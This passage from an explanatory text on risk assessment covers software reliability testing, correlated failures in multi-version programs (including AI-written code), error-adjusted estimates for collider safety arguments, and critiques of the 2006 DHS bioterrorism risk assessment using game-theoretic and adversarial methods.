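*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies these limits to the computers that control aircraft, using a requirement of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

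A program that just meets Butler and Finelli's requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. Demonstrating the rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long, and no copy could fail during the test.

Finding and repairing faults can take far too long to bring a program's failure probability down to a very small target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures surface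 first, so each later repair removes one that causes failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Programs that fail together

Since engineers protect hardware with spare components, it seems natural to protect software with spare programs. Several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution is

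3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the versions fail independently, a system that executes once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours, and testing would only need to last long enough to measure a single version. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

Measuring how often the versions fail together is as hard as the original problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and a joint failure occurs once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably reveal no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, more than 300 times too low. Experiments can disprove independence for unreliable programs but cannot establish it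 for very reliable ones.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, then ran every version on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Common-cause failures in hardware often come from a shared component or room, but these programmers shared neither. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the joint failures to some inputs being harder than others. If one input in 1,000 defeats half of all competent programmers and the rest defeat none, each version fails on 1 input in 2,000 on average. Two versions would both fail on 1 input in 4 million if their failures were independent. In this example they both fail on 1 in 4,000, even though the programmers worked separately.

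In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. They used 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

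Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. Roughly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each, because two of their three members shared a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that research on AI-written programs has mostly measured whether they are correct and how much they differ, and neither measure shows whether they fail on the same inputs.

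### Where testing works

Butler and Finelli's waiting times are so long partly because a flight computer processes about ten inputs a second, each of which could cause a failure. A program that acts rarely handles far fewer inputs in the same ten hours. If a tester can run each case in a tenth of a second, the average wait for the first failure is much shorter.

| How often the program receives an input | Average wait for the first failure |
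|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

The shorter times are optimistic, because slow systems tend to do more work on each input and the tester needs to know the right answer every time. But the principle suits safety devices that sit idle until something goes wrong. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Thirty thousand tests without a failure are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. If a plant needs a lower rate, its designers can add a separate safety mechanism.

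A program with few possible inputs is easier still, because engineers can try them all. Ashmore's team tested an existing control program at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine can test all of the about 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches in less than a day. For a monitor that shuts down a machine in an emergency, testers might need to cover only the inputs that ought to trigger it. Exhaustive tests can show only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

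Aviation achieves high reliability in other ways, which a later section describes. All the successes in this section depend on tests in which failure is harmless. Nobody can run 30,000 harmless tests of a planetary disaster, so estimates of such risks rest mainly on argument.

### When the argument may be wrong

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, called for a correction. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, then

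P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A). In their example, a reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1 per cent. A report that declares a catastrophe impossible is in the same position, since P(X | A) = 0 leaves the rest of the formula untouched. For an everyday risk the correction hardly matters. It might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

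Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies the asteroid's position and speed and which planets to include, and a calculation. The theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose, as Newton's laws are for asteroids. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and calculation errors are independent of the rest,

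P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was more than a hundred times too low because his theory left out the heat generated by underground radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another used metric.

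To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from scientific publishing and hospitals. Journals in the MEDLINE medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but by one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors.

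None of these rates measures P(not A) directly. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, many of which would not change a paper's conclusion, and hospital staff have less time to check their calculations than physicists do. On the other hand, journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed, so retraction rates miss other flawed papers. One in 1,000 is only a guess at P(not A) for a single careful argument, though a reasonable one.

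### The collider safety reports

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. *Safety of the LHC*, a page by CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about a million LHC experiments on Earth.

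After a million harmless experiments, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the risk from the next one at about 3 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people in the world, that bound still allows about 20,000 expected deaths. Cosmic-ray collisions provide a much longer record, since CERN estimates that more than 10 trillion such experiments occur naturally across the universe every second. But these collisions differ from those in a machine because their debris flies on at great speed, while debris from a machine's head-on collisions may be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

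A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) addressed this difference by tracing hypothetical strangelets through space until newly forming stars absorbed them. It put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

The argument turned out to be flawed. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our planet's survival is weak evidence of safety, because no one would be left to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but this case gives no reason to think that such flaws usually hide a danger, since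 the corrected estimate was lower than the original.

Critics of the LHC worried more about microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

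In the resulting 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the black holes would be safe. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In CERN's official safety review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues likewise argued that the black holes should decay, and that if they were stable, cosmic rays would already have left some in the Earth and other bodies.

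Each of the three arguments assumes that the one before it has failed, which makes the combination much stronger than a longer version of any single argument. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But arguments can share causes of failure, as pumps can. If 5 per cent of the flaws in any one argument would also sink the other two, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times higher.

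The collider reports gave some grounds for suspecting shared causes. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists work there, and all five members of the official safety group came from its theory division. Johnson quotes one of them, John Ellis, calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", although Ellis added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. This doesn't make the physics wrong, but it does mean that several papers from one community are weaker evidence than the same number from people with nothing at stake. Ord and colleagues recommended having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove the danger, each criticising the other in turn.

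### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that a reported probability of one in a billion can fall very little but rise a great deal, so allowing for possible flaws raises the estimate on average. The adjustment would go the other way for a reported probability close to certainty. Their argument is strongest when the report gives a best estimate. Many safety reports, including the RHIC analysis, give a ceiling built from pessimistic assumptions, and the real risk can be below that ceiling even if the argument for it is flawed.

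Critics have also complained that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. Where a mechanism exists, some doubt will always remain, but independent arguments can reduce it until P(X | not A) × P(not A) is small compared with the stakes. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

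The weakest input is P(X | not A), because the safety report does not cover what happens if it is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the cautious rule of assuming that an engineering system fails whenever an assumption does. This sets P(X | not A) at 1 and gives a dependable upper limit on P(X). In the one-in-a-billion example the limit is 1 in 1,000, which for a collider would mean 6.5 million expected deaths. Following the rule would mean abandoning almost every new experiment that someone could connect to a global disaster.

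Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure this low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the existing report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety. This is a fair reason to ask for more work, but it is not evidence that the figure is higher than 0.15 per cent. A physicist could reasonably point out that disaster requires black holes to form, fail to evaporate, remain in the Earth and then grow quickly.

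Splitting P(X | not A) by type of flaw makes it easier to think about. The figures below are invented.

| Flaw | Chance of the flaw | Chance of catastrophe if it exists | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Model omits something | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Theory is inadequate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |

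The theory is the least likely part to be wrong, but it accounts for 98 per cent of the added risk because an error in it can remove every reason for expecting safety. An error in the calculation usually leaves most of those reasons in place. On these figures, having a second team repeat the calculation would reduce the added risk very little. Observations that hold whichever theory is true, such as the survival of dense stars, would reduce it much more.

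The LHC has since run for years without harm. By the 3/n rule, this record provides little evidence about a chance as small as one in a million, and none about slow dangers. Johnson notes that, in Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there were one extra dimension, so the case against that scenario still depends on evidence from stars.

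### The collider in court

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries, but no court stopped the collider. *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, in Scientific American, reports that a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008 because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that a speculative fear of future harm gave the plaintiff no standing to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the 2008 start-up but left a claim about the right to life to be decided later, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

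Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010), considered the risk itself. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to make CERN keep to energies that older accelerators had already used. The judges agreed with her that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Current science must rule out an apocalyptic outcome for all practical purposes. But however large the feared harm, the judges also required a coherent account of how it would happen. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that they threw out her appeal because she could not give one. General distrust of physics was not enough, and neither was a demand that the state refute her. The judges contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, where everybody agreed that the radioactivity was lethal and disputed only whether engineers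 could contain it.

Like Ord and colleagues' reply about the pencil, this requirement screens out warnings that have no mechanism behind them, but it does not measure the chance that the experts are wrong. The judges acknowledged that scientific knowledge is always open to correction, but let the government rely on what scientists currently treat as established. When a court in Münster rejected another challenge in 2012, it cited CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 (Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*). The 2003 report had dismissed the danger from black holes on the grounds that they would evaporate, and CERN had since commissioned further arguments because that one was in doubt.

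Johnson thinks judges can examine the reliability of an argument without deciding the physics. They can ask who has a career at stake, how the organisation treats dissent, and how many judgement calls the argument contains. They can also compare what experts say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. For example, physicists had proposed using colliders to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and a judge could ask how that uncertainty fits with a safety argument that relies on the radiation. The answers would help a court estimate P(not A). To estimate P(X | not A), the court would still need an explanation of how the harm could happen.

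## Risks from adversaries who adapt

An adaptive adversary is a person or group that observes the defences and changes plans to get round them. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for equipment such as pumps and valves, which cannot adapt in this way. In 2006 the American government used the same method to assess the risk from terrorists.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

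A presidential directive of April 2004 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The main result was a ranking of 28 biological agents by expected deaths. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that officials were meant to use the assessment to find weak points and decide which countermeasures to pay for first.

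The analysts took their method from the nuclear industry. In a briefing that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle called the translation of the method from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward". The analysts' event tree had 17 stages, from how often a group would start an attack to how the authorities would respond. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, counts five stages at which the authorities might detect or stop the attack. At the other 12, the attackers made a choice, such as which target to hit.

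Experts supplied the probabilities because nobody had a count of terrorists' choices, as reactor analysts can have of how often a valve sticks. For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an average and gave some indication of the range around it. The computer then analysed each agent separately, drawing 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges. One agent's tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more.

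Finally, the analysts combined the 28 results using the experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to choose each agent. Three agents accounted for about 80 per cent of the total probability. An agent could therefore rank high because it was deadly or because the experts thought terrorists were likely to choose it, and the charts did not show which reason applied.

### An output, not an input

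DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The council's committee, led by the systems engineer Gregory Parnell, objected most to the probabilities assigned to terrorists' choices. It wrote that, in a problem this complex, such a probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, terrorists who heard about it would be more likely to choose that agent, and the government would be more likely to prepare for it. But all the probabilities of choice in the 2006 tree would stay as the experts had set them. The committee also doubted that experts could work through all of a terrorist's alternatives and their likely results in their heads and report the answer as a number.

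Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, later drew an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using this method beforehand, they argued, would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because any tree with thousands of branches gives each scenario a tiny probability, and adding up the scenarios gives the total risk. The method fails if the experts' probabilities are too low, or if they stay the same after the defences change.

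A small invented example shows the effect of a change in defences. A terrorist group will attack one of two targets, and a successful attack on either costs 1,000. Experts put the probability of an attack on target A at 0.7 and on target B at 0.3. An attack on A would succeed with probability 0.5 and one on B with probability 0.4. The expected loss is

0.7 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 350 + 120 = 470

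The government can buy a defence that cuts the success rate at A to 0.1. If the probabilities of attack stay the same, the expected loss falls to 70 + 120 = 190, a saving of 280. But a group that picks the best target would attack A if it were undefended, for an expected loss of 500, and would switch to B once A was defended, for an expected loss of 400. The defence then saves only 100. If it costs 200, it is worth buying under the first assumption but not under the second.

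The mistake can also change which defence looks best. Suppose the same budget could instead cut the success rate to 0.3 at both targets.

| Defence | Success rate at A | Success rate at B | Expected loss with fixed probabilities | Expected loss if the group picks the best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 470 | 500 |
| Everything at A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 190 | 400 |
| Split between A and B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 | 300 |

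An analyst using fixed probabilities would put everything at A. Against a group that picks the best target, splitting the money is better.

### The committee's other complaints

The committee told the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS (2008) accepted many of the recommendations but rejected this conclusion and the main arguments for it. It was responding to a draft it had received in January 2008 for a security check.

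The analysts divided every result by the total risk, so that the 28 risks added up to 1, and their report did not give the total. The committee pointed out that the figures would stay the same even if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. DHS answered that its customers in the White House had wanted relative risks, and that removing the division was a "push of a button" change. Relative risks may be enough for choosing which vaccine to develop first, but they cannot show whether any vaccine is worth its cost.

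The two sides also disagreed about a formula for the number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected total after a first success is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula in the 2006 report gives 1.25, and Battelle's correction gives 91. DHS called the first formula a typographical error and said it had not affected the results, because it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total risk. This defence works only because DHS had left out the absolute figures, which was the committee's other complaint. The committee thought the calculation was pointless anyway, since a first attack would change how attackers and defenders behaved, and every probability in the tree would then be out of date.

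The committee saw no need to collect ranges for the probabilities, because expected deaths depend only on the average probability. If experts think a branch has either a 10 or a 30 per cent chance, and consider both equally likely, the calculation can use 20 per cent. DHS replied that without the ranges its readers would have taken the ranking as settled. The committee is right about expected deaths, but an official who wants to know whether the third-ranked agent is really worse than the fourth also needs to see how far the experts' doubts could change the order.

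The committee also complained that the models of how disease spreads needed data that nobody had. DHS said that the committee had criticised a model planned for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used models of that type for only 6 of the 28 agents.

DHS also questioned why the committee had changed its mind, since its interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had since received the full 2006 report. According to DHS's records, copies had gone to the chair and another key member in October 2006, shortly before the committee first issued the interim report.

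### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS said that the experts had already allowed for terrorists' intelligence, because analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving their figures. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could do this. (The committee understood from the documents that most of the experts worked for Battelle.) DHS could therefore answer the criticism that the assessment left out what terrorists want, but not the criticism that the figures stayed fixed when the defences changed.

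DHS had also commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to consult seven leading experts. Five of them, including John Garrick, who helped write the 1981 definition of risk, agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA alone but wanted to add other methods to it. The seven may not have known the 2006 assessment, so their answers support the general method more than its use in that assessment. DHS added that a simpler analysis, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking.

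In December 2008 Parnell and colleagues restated their case and said that nothing in the new 2008 assessment would change it. Ezell and von Winterfeldt replied in the same journal with *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009), and Ezell, Bennett and colleagues followed with a longer defence, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). Neither side was neutral. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and DHS complained that Parnell had spent a year presenting his own model at conferences as the best solution.

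The defence defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Ezell and colleagues conceded that threat is by far the hardest to estimate, but argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether it concerns terrorism, an earthquake or a machine. The analyst estimates the threat given current security measures and current terrorists, and estimates it again when the government adds a security measure.

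Ezell and colleagues also argued that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. An expert who cannot say how likely a difficult attack is may still be confident that a simpler one is more likely. Event trees break an enormous range of possible attacks into parts that people can judge, and companies that advise insurers on terrorism already use something similar. Ezell and colleagues recommended using game theory and other tools alongside PRA, which they did not claim was sufficient by itself.

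Re-estimating the probability of attack can give the right answer in the two-target example. If q is the probability that the group attacks B after the government defends A, the expected loss is 100 + 300q. Leaving q at 0.3 gives 190. An expert who realises that the group will probably switch might raise q to 0.9, which gives 370. But the analyst has to ask the experts again for every defence on the list, and the choice between defences then depends on their guesses about q. The committee wanted methods that calculate q from the attackers' aims and options.

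### Preparing for the attacker's best reply

The committee's simplest proposal was to keep most of the 2006 tree and replace each guess about a terrorist's choice with whichever branch would do the most damage. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, proposed a more ambitious method, defender-attacker-defender optimisation. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and attacks, and the defender limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available. The best plan solves

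z* = min_w max_x min_y [ Σ damage(d, a) · w_d · x_a − Σ mitigate(d, a, m) · x_a · y_dm ]

The sums run over the defence strategies d, the attacks a and the responses m. The variable w_d is 1 for the strategy the defender chooses and 0 for the rest, x_a is the probability that the attacker chooses attack a, and y_dm is the share of the defender's effort that goes into response m. The defender tries to minimise the total, while the attacker tries to maximise it. Linear-programming duality, a standard technique, turns the three steps into a single minimisation that ordinary software can solve.

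In an example from the paper, one strategy leaves the defender open to damage of 6, 8 or 7 from three possible attacks. The defender has two possible responses. One reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack only, by 2. If the defender divides the effort equally between them, the second attack does 8 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5 and the third does 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. No other division gives a lower worst case, and the attacker does best by choosing the second or third attack with equal probability. The calculation produces those probabilities, as the committee wanted.

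The example is slightly too pessimistic, because the defender has to divide the effort without knowing which attack has happened. If the defender could identify the attack before responding, the worst case would be 6.

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can see any investment large enough to protect a whole country. They also assume that the attacker knows how much damage each attack would do, and wants to maximise whatever harm the defender most wants to prevent. DHS called this unrealistic. Even the American government, after years of building models, could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and terrorists would have no comparable models. Their aims are also too complex to express as one quantity. A realistic model would need an estimate of how much damage the terrorists *expected* to do, and intelligence agencies already struggle to find out what terrorists are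 doing.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the review, treats the model as deliberately cautious. The model does not have to predict what terrorists will do. If terrorists know less than the model assumes, or have different goals, the damage should be lower than the calculated figure, provided the damage estimates are right.

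However, planning for an adversary who adapts can increase the expected loss if the adversary doesn't adapt. In the two-target example, splitting the money guarantees an expected loss of no more than 300. If the group had kept attacking A 70 per cent of the time, defending A alone would have reduced the expected loss to 190, which is 110 less than with the split.

Secrecy can help the defender. The committee assumed that nobody could hide the big investments, but thought that the government might conceal how well it could limit the damage after an attack. Concealing this is worthwhile only if knowing it would change which attack the terrorists prefer.

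Parnell and two colleagues at the West Point military academy, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, later compared the two approaches. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports their finding that the standard analysis may not capture the effect of an intelligent attacker's intentions. For example, if the two-target example had a third target, where an attack would succeed with probability 0.9 but experts saw only a 5 per cent chance of an attack, its expected loss would be 45. That would put it last in a standard ranking, but a group that wanted to do the most damage would attack it first. Parnell, Smith and Moxley used made-up data for their own bioterrorism example, so it cannot show how far the 2006 ranking was wrong.

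### Game theory

Game theory also covers situations in which neither side sees the other's choice. Suppose the government has one team of guards, who would cut the success rate to 0.1 at whichever target they protect, and can move them in secret. The expected losses are:

| | Group attacks A | Group attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Guards at A | 100 | 400 |
| Guards at B | 500 | 100 |

If the guards always stayed at A, the group would eventually learn this and attack B. The government does better to choose the guards' location at random and keep it secret, placing them at A four times out of seven. This cuts the expected loss from 400 to about 271, whichever target the group attacks. The group should attack A three times out of seven. These two plans form an equilibrium because neither side can improve its result by changing its own plan alone.

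Game theory can also explain why several defenders might all fail to protect themselves. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags if it also accepts bags from airlines that do not screen. The committee noted that such a game can have two equilibria, one in which everybody invests in security and one in which nobody does. The calculation does not determine which will occur.

Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options and aims, knows that the other side knows its own, and so on. The 4/7 in the example is correct only if the group sees the same four numbers as the government. If the group cares more about publicity than damage, its payoffs are different and it may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. The committee's version allowed for some uncertainty by generating many random tables of losses, solving each one and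 counting how often each decision came out best. This shows whether the advice depends on the exact numbers, but it still assumes that both sides know the same table each time.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, and works out what an attacker with each combination of them would do. If t stands for a type of attacker, the probability of attack a after defence d is

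P(a | d) = sum of P(t) over every type t whose best choice is a when the defence is d

Suppose the government is thinking of putting everything at A. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the group wants to do as much damage as possible and will find out about the new defence, in which case it would attack B. It believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the group has the same aim but will not find out, and a 25 per cent chance that it wants to attack A for its symbolic value whatever the odds. In both cases the group would attack A. The probability of an attack on B is therefore 0.6, and the expected loss is 100 + 300 × 0.6 = 280, slightly less than the loss of 300 from splitting the money.

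This method deals with DHS's objection to the perfectly informed attacker, since a badly informed attacker can be included as another type. But it makes the shortage of data worse, because somebody has to estimate what terrorists want and believe. In this example, defending A is the better choice only if the chance of a switch to B is below two-thirds, so an expert who raised the estimate of that chance from 60 to 70 per cent would reverse the advice. The analysis can also go wrong if the real attacker is of a type that nobody listed, or is trying to guess what the defender believes about attackers. An analyst can model those guesses too, but only to a limited depth.

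Experts still have to guess a group's aims, but those aims probably change less than its plans do when a new defence appears. The same estimates can therefore be used to compare many defences.

### What the attacker might find out

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell and colleagues with a series of invented cases. In one, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker sees the ranking and chooses the middle attack, avoiding the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look unlikely to work. The attacks the experts thought most likely therefore have no chance of happening. The example depends on the attacker seeing the ranking, but the 2006 results were classified.

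Another case works even if the ranking stays secret. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a standard analysis would spend everything on defending against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker turns to A. Defending only against B then saves

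0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

on average, while defending against both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

The difference is modest, but a defender who followed the standard analysis would choose the wrong defence. The experts' figures of 30 and 60 per cent were correct, but the attacker acted on information the experts lacked.

Past records can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's cases, attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100, or 46 per cent, and attacks of type B 110 times out of 1,011, or 11 per cent. The defender concludes that its defences are weaker against A. But the attackers know that their elite members carried out 1,000 of the type A attacks and only 11 of the type B attacks, so A's higher success rate may reflect the skill of those members.

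| | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% | 10% |
| All attackers | 46% | 11% |

For both groups of attackers, attack B is about twice as likely to succeed as attack A. A defender who strengthens the defences against A will push both groups towards B, which suits them better.

Ezell and colleagues could answer that a good expert would ask about the attackers' research and training before giving a figure. Brown and Cox recommend modelling these activities, but object to analysts who stop at a single probability based on their own information. For cases where nobody knows what the attacker might find out, they suggest robust optimisation, which means listing all the attack probabilities that fit the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them.

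In the two-target example, a government might know only that the chance of a switch to B is between 0.3 and 0.9. Defending A would then leave an expected loss of between 190 and 370, while splitting the money would leave a loss of 300 whatever happened, so robust optimisation favours the split. If better intelligence brought the upper limit below two-thirds, defending A would be the better choice. The method uses partial knowledge about terrorists without requiring an exact figure, but its advice depends on the range the analysts think possible.

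All these methods can compare only the attacks that somebody has put into the model, a limit they share with the nuclear event trees. The committee suggested using red teams to check the scenarios, though a red team cannot show how to divide a budget between defences.

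## Testing a system by attacking it

A red team attacks a system or plan, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It may come up with attacks that nobody has put into a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the American military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

The National Research Council committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment thought red teams should immerse themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs, and try to win. It contrasted this with TOPOFF 3, then the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise the United States had held. The attacks followed a script, so the exercise tested only the response.

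### Four kinds of test

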